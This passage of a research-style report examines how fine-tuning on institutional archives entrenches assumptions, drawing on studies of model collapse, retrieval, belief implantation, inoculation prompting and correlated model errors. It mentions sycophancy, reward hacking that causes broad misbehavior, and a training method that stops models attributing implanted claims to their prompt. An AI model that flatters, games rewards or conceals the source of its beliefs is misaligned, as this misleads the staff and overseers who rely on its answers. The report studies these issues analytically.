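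Two 2026 simulations use a different design, in which researchers or firms search for good combinations of interdependent choices. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) gave simulated scientists an AI that recommended the same best practice to everyone. The AI helped only under narrow conditions, such as when its part of the problem was largely separate from the rest and scientists used it moderately. Otherwise, the community settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each scientist's situation helped under a wider range of conditions. For the hospital, this would mean giving the emergency department and the finance office different advice, and someone would have to write down how their situations differ.

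In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms that learn from each other, without AI. They built a shared catalogue of practices common among leading firms, then completely changed which choices worked well. Fewer than one in twelve of the practices lost support. Counting how many documents in an organization's archive rely on an assumption would therefore be a poor way to check whether it still holds.

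### Model collapse and the loss of rare views

Training on model output can also damage the model itself. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models lost rare content first and later produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

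Later work showed that much of the damage came from discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model they could solve exactly, the error stayed below about 1.64 ($\pi^2/6$) times its starting level, however many generations they added. The error kept growing when each generation's output replaced the previous data. Their language models also did not collapse when the data accumulated.

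Organizations seldom delete their archives, so a tuned model is unlikely to degrade until it writes nonsense. But a minority view can disappear from its output much sooner, while the text still reads well.

Of the hospital's 100 reports, 90 name winter and ten name summer. Suppose a model learns these shares exactly, writes 100 new reports, and is then trained only on those. At a sampling temperature of 1, the expected share of summer reports stays at 10%, but a rarer view can disappear by chance. A view found in one report out of 100 has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of appearing in none of the next 100.

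Lower temperatures are much worse for the minority. At $T = 0.5$, each round squares the odds of summer, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81 after one round and 1 to 6,561 after two. Staff approval can have a similar effect. If staff approve summer drafts half as often as winter ones, the odds fall to 1 to 288 after five rounds, even at a temperature of 1. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues similarly found that favoring high-quality images in each round of training image generators kept the quality up but reduced the variety.

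They also found that enough fresh real data in every round prevented the decline. Suppose that 20 of the 100 reports in each round come from people, who still name summer 10% of the time, and a model writes the other 80 at $T = 0.5$. If $s$ is the share of summer reports in one round, the share in the next is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}.$$

The dissenting share of the archive settles at about 2%, nearly all of it from the human reports. Yet only about one in 2,300 drafts from the model trained on that archive names summer. Fresh human text can keep a view from dying out even when people who rely on the model's drafts rarely see it.

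The calculation also assumes that the human authors keep their own opinions and keep writing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model in which they may not. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI answers the question, the doctor makes less effort, the shared knowledge shrinks, and the AI that draws on it gets worse. In the economic model, this knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The hospital could watch for this by tracking how many reports staff write without a draft from the AI.

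### Algorithmic doctrinal reinforcement

A retired Indian naval commander has argued that a cycle like this has already affected a war. Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, describes military AI as a loop in which each stage seems sensible on its own:

1. **Doctrine input.** Planners build assumptions into the system, such as that an adversary's past behavior predicts its intentions. The system treats them as axioms instead of hypotheses.
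2. **AI training.** The system learns from historical data that reflects the same assumptions, so it appears to confirm them.
3. **Filtered output.** The system can generate unlikely but severe scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores. They end up in annexes or don't reach the briefing at all.
4. **Reinforcement.** Commanders under time pressure accept output that fits doctrine, because only a departure from it needs a justification. Each acceptance strengthens the assumptions.
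5. **Attention-gating failure.** The software ranks scenarios by confidence, relevance and fit with the user's intent, so decision-makers never see the unlikely ones.

Srivatsan adds that sycophancy makes the loop worse. The remedies Srivatsan proposes include running models with different assumptions side by side and having commanders state, before an operation, what observations would show that the plan's assumptions are wrong.

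The hypothesis is most persuasive about ranking. Suppose one scenario has a 60% chance of happening and would do one unit of damage, while another has a 2% chance and would do 100 units. The expected damage is 0.6 units for the first and 2 for the second, but a list sorted by probability puts the second far below the first. This mistake can also occur when a staff officer ranks the scenarios, or when the list comes from a spreadsheet or a general model, so it isn't specific to tuned models.

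### The evidence from the Iran war

Srivatsan says four cases from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel validate the hypothesis. Testing that claim requires knowing which systems the military used and how developers had trained them.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to propose and rank about 1,000 targets during the campaign's first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Neither Kane and Chaudhry nor Srivatsan cite evidence that anyone had trained Claude on military doctrine. After the war had begun, officials still described training on classified data as something the Pentagon planned to do. Classified training could have happened without any public record, but the known facts are consistent with a general model that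 received military data as input. The case therefore provides no evidence about entrenchment through fine-tuning.

The first case is a strike on a primary school in Minab. Iran says the strike killed at least 153 people, according to a BBC headline that Srivatsan cites. Srivatsan says the targeting system relied on satellite images from when the site was still a Revolutionary Guard complex. If so, outdated data is enough to explain the error, because a human analyst with the same images could have made it too. Srivatsan calls old data "doctrinally reinforcing", but by that definition any outdated record would count as evidence for the hypothesis. The BBC report is also from March 1, too early to be good evidence of how the military chose the target.

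In the second case, Srivatsan says that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour, which left people no time for real review. That rate equals 1,000 targets divided by 24 hours, so it may be an average rather than a measurement of how reviewers worked. It also doesn't show how much time they had for each target unless we know how many reviewers there were. Ten people could spend about 14 minutes on each target, and 100 could spend more than two hours. Two of the articles Srivatsan cites here can't show what reviewers did in Iran, because one appeared in January, before the war, and the other is from 2024 and about Gaza.

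Hasty review is still a plausible problem. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to recommendations because they are fluent and give precise coordinates. They also note that the Pentagon's January strategy required it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that it had not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. Speed and trust in the model could lead to poor decisions even if the model had never been trained on any doctrine.

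In the third case, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked energy facilities in the Gulf. Srivatsan says that AI had assigned such scenarios a low probability because Iran had previously relied on proxies. But Srivatsan provides no forecast from any AI system, and the sources cited cover either the effects of the attacks or military AI in general. Iran had threatened to close the strait many times, so planners could have considered the threat and discounted it without AI.

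A forecast can be sound even if it gave a low probability to something that later happened. If a system listed 20 independent scenarios and correctly gave each a 5% chance, at least one would happen 64% of the time. Someone who afterward looked only at a scenario that happened would conclude that the system had failed.

The fourth case is closest to the hypothesis. Srivatsan says that planning tools favored "contained escalation", marked the alternatives as low confidence and moved them to annexes. The claim cites a Cato Institute commentary on the war, *A Strategic Failure in Iran*. Srivatsan doesn't quote or identify any of the annexes, so there is no way to tell whether a model ranked the alternatives low, staff cut them from the briefing, or leaders read them and went ahead anyway.

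The military could check this if it kept the ranked lists of scenarios its systems produced and the briefings that followed. Investigators could then see where each warning disappeared. To find out whether doctrine was responsible, they would also need to run the same planning questions through a copy of the model without the doctrine in its training or prompt.

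## Training choices that limit what a model absorbs

An organization that puts its documents in the prompt instead of training on them can remove them at any time and ask the same question again to compare the answers. Staff can also replace an outdated document within minutes. An organization worried about entrenchment should therefore first ask whether it needs to train a model at all.

### Retrieval instead of training

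The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that companies already use retrieval by default when they want a model to answer questions about their own documents. A model using retrieval is as accurate as a fine-tuned one on some tests but not on others.

The closest comparison to office use comes from the carmaker BMW. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions and answers from 2,168 sections of BMW's car manuals and 3,456 internal tickets about quality problems. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning.

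Fine-tuning also cut GPT-4o's average answer about the manuals from 166 tokens to 26, probably because the training answers averaged only 15. With retrieval alone, the average was 55. An answer of 26 tokens can state a rule but has little room to add that the rule may be out of date. A tuned model could therefore raise fewer doubts just because it learned to be brief. An engineer could avoid this by writing longer training answers.

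Tests on smaller models gave mixed results:

| Test | General model | With retrieval | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events of 2024 (Yang and colleagues) | 33% | 75% | 39% with continued pretraining, 88% with supervised fine-tuning |
| Medical licensing exam (Buskila) | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Military doctrine and news (Park and colleagues) | 77% | 81% | 86% |

The first row comes from *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on events that happened after their training data ended. The training and test questions shared a multiple-choice format and came from the same passages, so supervised fine-tuning partly taught the model how to take the test. The second row comes from *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026). In that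 study, retrieval gave the model explanations written for a different exam, which may explain why it hardly helped.

Continued pretraining works better when engineers first rewrite the documents in many ways. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), this method raised a small model's accuracy on questions about a small set of texts from 39.5% to 56.2%, an increase more than 80% as large as the one from retrieval. This fits the earlier finding that models use a false claim widely only after training on many kinds of documents. Rewriting the hospital's documents would therefore help a model learn the hospital's procedures, but it would also teach the model the winter assumption more thoroughly.

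Training on an archive doesn't necessarily help a model summarize documents from it either. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization*, trained an adapter for an early Llama model on 6,263 documents from the US National Archives. The share of unusable summaries fell from about 36% to 15%, but the general model's usable summaries stayed closer to the topics of the source document, scoring about 0.89 out of 1 compared with 0.83 for the tuned model. The tuned model may have been summarizing harder documents, since it produced usable text for some documents where the general model had not.

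### When documents conflict with what a model knows

The weakness of retrieval is that a model may accept whatever document it receives. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 450 factual questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a sentence that stated a false answer. The table shows how often five general models gave that false answer.

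| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Model answered first, then saw the sentence | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Deferring was often reasonable, because without the sentence the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. They also held on to well-known facts more than obscure ones. When Claude had already given an answer, it switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most famous. A general model would probably defer to the hospital on its internal affairs, but might keep some doubts about a plan that ignores heatwaves.

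A manager can use this result by asking the model what usually puts hospitals under pressure in July before showing it the staffing manual. The instruction in the last column, to set the document aside, is less useful in an office because a good reviewer has to use the manual and doubt it at the same time. The experiment did not test an instruction to do both.

Models also write fluently from data that contradicts their knowledge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned lists of facts into text. The main judge, a language model, rated the results only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the facts were false. The gap was three to four times as large with a second judge, but still small. A model asked to draft the July plan from the hospital's figures may write it smoothly even if it would question those figures when asked about them.

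The documents can also contradict each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. They measured the effect of naming the sources as

$$P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}),$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the model chooses the first table's answer. Most models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

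The models preferred a government's table to a social media user's when each appeared once. When the user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it instead, although the second copy added no evidence. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. Telling the models to judge sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. When the researchers instead named two social media users above a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government's table, and the shift was only about 6 points.

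The hospital's document store has the same problem, because dozens of staffing plans may contain the same paragraph about winter. Software could merge the copies before the model reads them and list the departments that used the paragraph. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is harder in real collections than in their experiment. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) provides about 500,000 synthetic company documents for testing such software, including near-duplicates, misfiled papers and contradictions.

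The dissenting report also has to reach the model in the first place. If the software picked three of the hospital's 100 reports at random, the chance of getting at least one of the ten that name summer would be

$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 27\%.$$

With ten reports, the chance would be about 67%. Real software ranks passages by how well they match the question, so a question phrased in the hospital's usual terms could do worse than chance. An engineer can fix this by reserving one place for a document that disagrees with the others. It is much harder to guarantee that a disagreeing view will appear in a model's answer if the model learned it in training.

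### Training a model to believe what its prompt states

Another method combines training with the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger tried to build one model that would treat as true any claim placed in a special tag, instead of training a new model for each claim. They trained it on about 500,000 synthetic documents covering 1,025 claims. Each document followed a tag that stated its claim, and they computed the loss only on the document's text.

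They then put new false claims in the tag. A version trained on 10,000 claims acted on the new claim without mentioning the tag in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the general model. But when a user pushed back or asked a question that assumed the truth, the model abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs trained in directly.

For an organization, that weakness could be an advantage. The hospital could state its official positions in the tag, and staff could remove them to get a second view. This works only if the training doesn't affect the model's answers when the tag is missing. In one version, a model trained only on tagged documents still asserted the false claims 56% of the time without the tag. The researchers fixed this by training with smaller steps and by adding ordinary questions that had no relevant claim in the tag, with answers from the general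 model.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from attributing claims to its prompt, because they wanted it to treat them as its own knowledge. Before that stage, the model cited its source fairly often, especially when the tag contained a policy document instead of a single sentence. The hospital should want its model to cite sources, since a manager who reads "according to the staffing policy" knows which document to check. Raters who mark down such phrases as clumsy could train a model to omit its sources.

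### Limiting how far the weights move

An organization that decides to train a model can limit how much the model changes, usually to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training damages skills the model already had. The four common methods are replay, low-rank adapters, a penalty for moving away from the general model, and averaging the old and new weights.

Replay usually reduces forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay cut forgetting to about a third on average without reducing what the models learned. Without replay, a model with 14 billion weights did worse after training than one with 1.5 billion. Replay can also help a model learn the new material. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which mixing in general text made training on new material up to about twice as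 data-efficient.

In *Wnuan* (2026), Shi, Qiu and colleagues, including an engineer from Beijing District Heating Group, trained Qwen3-32B on 221,294 question-and-answer pairs from a company's internal policies, technical standards and operating procedures. They used replay, which mixes general examples into the training data. After trying five amounts, they chose about one general example for every two from the company. The share of acceptable answers about company matters rose from 53% to 80%, while the average score on three general tests fell from 88.6 to 84.6.

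A further stage raised the first figure to 92%. Shi and colleagues collected 56,147 questions that the tuned model still got wrong and used reinforcement learning to train it on those. An automatic judge marked an answer wrong if it didn't match one derived from the company's documents. If the model had correctly disputed an outdated standard, the judge would probably have marked the answer wrong, and the question would have gone into the extra training. This stage could therefore have removed the model's remaining disagreements with the archive, including correct ones, but the team did not test whether this happened.

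Two recent studies found that low-rank adapters caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, despite their reputation for gentle training. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained models on Brazil's official clinical guidelines. With a smaller training set, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated tests by 1.9 points, and an adapter lowered them by 6.0. With a larger set, the losses were 4.7 and 7.7 points. Replay helped mainly with the smaller set, where it reduced the loss from ordinary fine-tuning to 1.4 points. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), an adapter also forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning, and it learned less. The main advantage of an adapter is that an engineer can detach it from the model.

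The third method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the organization's text. The second is a penalty for differences between the next-word probabilities of the general model, $p_0$, and those of the model in training, $p_\theta$, on a sample of general text. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two closer together. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, the penalty limited forgetting more than the other methods compared, with replay close behind. Text written by the general model worked as a substitute for its original training data. But a strong penalty can stop a model from learning. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the best results came from combining replay with a very weak penalty.

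Averaging takes place after training. If $\theta_0$ is the general model's weights and $\theta_A$ the tuned model's, the new weights are

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_A.$$

*Replay on Demand* (2026) uses this as a baseline for newer forms of replay. The result ranges from the general model at $\alpha = 0$ to the tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. For an adapter, the formula reduces to $W + \alpha BA$, so averaging only scales the adapter's update by $\alpha$.

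Averaging the two models' weights shrinks every change from fine-tuning by the same factor, whether the change reflects a useful abbreviation or a false assumption. In the invented test of planning memos, the general model caught 70% of the flaws and the tuned model 55%. If the log-odds of catching a flaw changed in proportion to the weights, which is at best roughly true, a half-and-half average would catch about 63%. It would also lose around half of what the tuned model had learned about the hospital's procedures.

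These studies measured performance on school subjects, instruction-following, medical knowledge and the prediction of general text, but not whether a tuned model still criticizes the organization. A model can keep all the measured abilities and still stop questioning the July plan. Replay and the penalty protect a model's behavior mainly on text like the general sample, which may contain no reviews of hospital plans. Replay also did little to weaken the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

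An engineer could use the same tools to preserve the model's criticism of the hospital's plans. Since a model's own text can serve as replay, the general model could review several hundred plans before training, and the engineer could mix those reviews into the training data. This would train the tuned model to keep objecting. It would probably also preserve the general model's false alarms, so someone who knows the procedures should remove those from the reviews first. The results on forgetting make this approach plausible, but they don't test it.

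### Labels for source, date and status

An engineer can also put a line above each document listing its author, its date, and whether it is still in force. If the loss excludes that line, the model can use it to predict the document without learning to write such lines. Ideally, the model would learn a claim as something the finance office believed in 2014 rather than as a fact.

The evidence that labeling documents works is mixed. Warnings that a document was false did little to stop models from learning plausible claims. Sutradhar and Roger's tag made models' beliefs depend on the prompt, but only with the right additional examples. The source labels in Schuster and colleagues' study affected how models chose between tables in a prompt, which is different from affecting what they learn in training. None of these experiments trained a model on an organization's real archive labeled with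 source, date and status.

Labels are easy to add, because most document systems already store the information. A reviewer could also use them to test the tuned model, by putting "report by an outside inspector" above a question instead of "hospital staffing plan" and checking whether the answer changes.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In *inoculation prompting*, the engineer labels the training data with an instruction that asks for the trait the model shouldn't learn, then removes the instruction when staff use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

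Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the model can predict the answers without changing how it behaves in general.

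The method also worked when only some of the examples had the unwanted trait. In another training set, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. An engineer at the hospital could similarly add "Assume that winter is the busiest season" to the staffing plans and leave the emergency department's reports unchanged.

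In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an institutional assumption. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and every other review a low one. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model trained normally did badly because it relied on the false rule. Instructing the model during training to score ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about a different subject, such as food, worked much less well.

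The engineer therefore has to know the assumption to name it. The wording also matters. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest trying each instruction on the untrained model first, since those that brought out the trait most strongly generally worked best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four sets of tests.

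*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method cut broad misbehavior caused by reward hacking by 75–90% when used to train a commercial model. But the paper also describes evidence that the method makes the trait depend on the prompt instead of removing it. Prompts that share keywords with the instruction, or even state its opposite, can bring the trait back.

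The hospital's everyday instructions to the tuned model would probably mention the hospital, its policies and perhaps its winter planning. If the training instruction used similar words, the winter assumption could reappear in daily work even though a test with plain questions had not revealed it. An auditor would have to test the model with the instructions staff use.

Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a temporary adapter. They first train the adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the real task, and discard it afterward. In nine setups, the simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits and left them much harder to trigger by accident than an instruction did, but it also lost more of the desired behavior. The averages were too uncertain to show how much better the new method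 was. Of the competing methods, a penalty for moving away from the general model did worst overall.

None of these experiments used an organization's official positions, and the unwanted traits they studied included languages, flattery, hate speech and harmful advice. The closest evidence on factual claims comes from Slocum and colleagues, whose instruction to pretend worked less well when placed above ordinary documents than in example conversations. Such instructions may therefore also work less well in continued pretraining on an archive.

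### Adding dissent and records of failure

The last choice is which documents to include. An organization can add inspectors' reports, outside critiques, minority opinions and investigations of failed projects. Unlike inoculation prompting, this doesn't require the engineer to know which assumption is false, because a critic may already have pointed it out.

Arithmetic gives a first idea of how many such documents are needed. Suppose an archive has $N$ documents on some question, $d$ of which dissent. To raise the dissenting share to $s$, the engineer has to add

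$$n = \frac{sN - d}{1 - s}$$

dissenting documents. In the hospital's 100 reports, ten already name summer, so 80 more would make the shares equal. If an army had 5,010 documents that bear on an assumption and only ten questioned it, raising the share to 20% would take 1,240 more. Few organizations have that many separate critiques of one belief.

An engineer who has only a few critiques can repeat or rewrite them. Training on each of the ten documents 125 times would have about the same effect on the average loss as adding 1,240 new ones, but the model might memorize their wording without using their content elsewhere. Rewriting them as budgets, lessons, and questions and answers should spread the content more widely, given how much variety helped with false claims. But this would also make one inspector's opinion look like a consensus, and a mistaken critique would spread just as well as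 a correct one. The engineer should record which documents are rewrites so nobody later counts them as independent evidence.

The right share is also uncertain. The Spanish and French experiment is limited evidence that a model's behavior roughly follows the proportions in its training data, because it tested only one mixture and concerned language rather than belief. A general model that already knows about heatwaves may need only a few reminders, while one that knows nothing about an army's supply system may need many examples. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which examines how models store contradictory training text, found only two notable earlier studies of such conflicts.

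The content of the added documents may matter more than their number. Claude models learned better behavior from examples that explained the reasons for it than from examples that only showed it. Similarly, a model should learn more from a report that explains how the winter assumption led to a shortage of beds in July than from a table that shows July with the highest number. Engineers could also turn such reports into examples in which the model identifies the faulty assumption in a plan, much as the checker for farm manuals learned to report differences.

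Dissent could also have less effect if it all comes from one kind of source. If every critique in the training data comes from an inspector, the model may learn that inspectors write this way and keep the hospital's view for everything else. Including criticism in ordinary planning documents, such as a section in each plan on how it could fail, should make this less likely.

None of the experiments described here measured how much dissent it takes to offset a large, uniform archive. A direct test would train copies of one general model on the same archive, varying the share of dissenting documents (say, 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%), then give each copy the planning memos with planted flaws. Comparing the effect of adding new critiques with that of repeating or rewriting existing ones would show whether an organization with only ten honest reports can increase their influence on the model. The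 test should also include assumptions that none of the added documents mention, because a model that learned to flag only the winter assumption would still miss the hospital's other unexamined assumptions.

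## Second opinions from other models and from people

An organization that adds critical documents to its training data still can't be sure that the tuned model will raise those criticisms when they matter. It can instead get a second opinion from another model or from people who don't share its assumptions.

### Running the general model beside the tuned one

The general model that the organization fine-tuned is usually the easiest source of a second opinion. Software can send each question to both models and show staff the two answers side by side. The manager who submits the July staffing plan would then see the tuned model's approval next to the general model's warning about heatwaves.

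In the invented test of planning memos, the two models together caught 160 of the 200 planted flaws, compared with 110 for the tuned model alone. At those rates, the pair would catch 80 of the 100 flawed memos that hospital staff submit each year, instead of the tuned model's 55. The pair would also raise between 380 and 513 false alarms instead of 133, depending on how often the two models object to the same sound memo. That is roughly 10 to 15 extra false alarms for each extra flawed memo caught.

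Staff might stop reading the general model's answers if most of its objections come from missing information about the hospital's rules, so the display should make the important differences easy to find. Two free-form answers will nearly always differ in length and wording, so it would help to ask both models for the same thing, such as the plan's weakest assumption and what would happen if it failed. The tuned model shouldn't write the summary of the differences, because it might leave out the heatwaves again. The general model should also answer before it receives the staffing manual.

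None of the studies described here tested this arrangement in an office. A known weakness is that both models start from the same weights and probably share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two were Llama models, one apparently an extension of the other's family that can also process images. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Training on an archive might make two models' answers differ more than that, but mainly on subjects the archive covers, and comparing the models would not reveal mistakes they share.

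### Models from several developers

Another developer's model may have different gaps. The Pentagon is moving its classified work to models from several suppliers, but for a different reason. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of this work had moved off Anthropic's models.

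Michael said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of who was right in that dispute. The leading model changes so often that the military could have been left with one that had fallen behind. This is a reason to have a replacement ready, which is different from wanting a second opinion. Michael also said that the models suit different missions and that users had found Grok much faster than the others. If an analyst asks only the fastest model, the other models the department has bought don't affect the answer.

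To get a second opinion, somebody has to send the same question to at least two models and compare the answers. Having several suppliers makes this possible, but Michael doesn't mention doing it in his reported remarks.

### How often models fail together

A second model exposes a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share is

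$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is each model's error rate. With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.6$, this gives $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.136$, or 13.6%. When the first model is wrong, the second is then also wrong 68% of the time instead of 20%. In the invented memo test, the two models' misses have a correlation of only about 0.29, which is why the general model helped so much there. A real pair might be more alike.

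Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so an organization that buys the best model from each of several developers may get less variety than it expects.

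The similarity also affects how well one model can check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, and this method overstated the scores of less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Staff will see some shared failures and miss others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures this. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, at least one model is wrong on 26.4% of questions. If the models pick the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures, the measure is

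$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.136}{0.264} \approx 31\%.$$

In the other 69% of cases the answers differ, so staff have a reason to check. A shared institutional assumption would probably fall in the 31% where the answers match, because two models that both fail to mention heatwaves appear to agree.

Taking a vote among models can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. A few of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a manager would still learn more from seeing the minority answer and its reasons than from only the winning answer.

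Forecasts show a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For errors of equal size, averaging $n$ forecasts reduces the variance of the error to

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

of its original value. For three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77, this is 85%, so consulting all three models reduces the variance by only 15%. Typical correlations between people's errors are 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would reduce the variance by 53%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event can make every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

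### Biases of outside models

Outside models also have their own assumptions. For *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested how language models approach foreign policy. International relations scholars designed 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs about crises, alliances and competition between great powers.

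Some models favored escalation much more than others, but all of them were more likely to recommend escalation in a crisis by the United States, Britain or France than by Russia or China. They also strongly preferred cooperation, especially in US and British foreign policy. A planner who compared several of these models could notice that one was unusually aggressive, but would have more trouble noticing a bias they all shared.

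The benchmark summary gives no figures for individual models, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. It is undated but describes ChatGPT Gov as newly announced, which suggests it was written in early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

CSIS recommends further fine-tuning to reduce such biases and fit models to national security needs. That could correct a real fault, but someone has to decide how much escalation is right. CSIS argues that the preference for cooperation may not reflect "the strategic realities of twenty-first-century geopolitics". An agency that trained its model on this judgment would replace an outside assumption with an institutional one. The outside model is still useful for comparison, as long as staff treat its answer as another fallible opinion.

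### Language models that argue with a group

An organization can also have a model argue against whatever a group seems about to decide. This method is called *devil's advocacy*, and groups have long used it by assigning one member to attack their preferred choice.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an LLM in that role with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate prediction program. The researchers had left most Black defendants with few prior crimes out of that program's training data, so it had a known blind spot. GPT-3.5 argued against the program's advice in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. It either raised a few points at the start or took part throughout.

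Accuracy rose significantly only when the model took part throughout and argued against the program. The improvement was small, and with four versions tested, a result this close to the threshold ($p = 0.047$) could be due to chance. It also came mainly from the kinds of cases the program had been trained on, not from its blind spot. The groups that decided most accurately rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a satisfaction survey might have led an organization to drop the most accurate version.

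Later experiments used *hidden-profile* tasks, in which each member of a group has some information that the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by combining it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) had 1,475 people in 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event. When GPT-4o encouraged people to share information, they shared more, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Human facilitators didn't improve decisions either.

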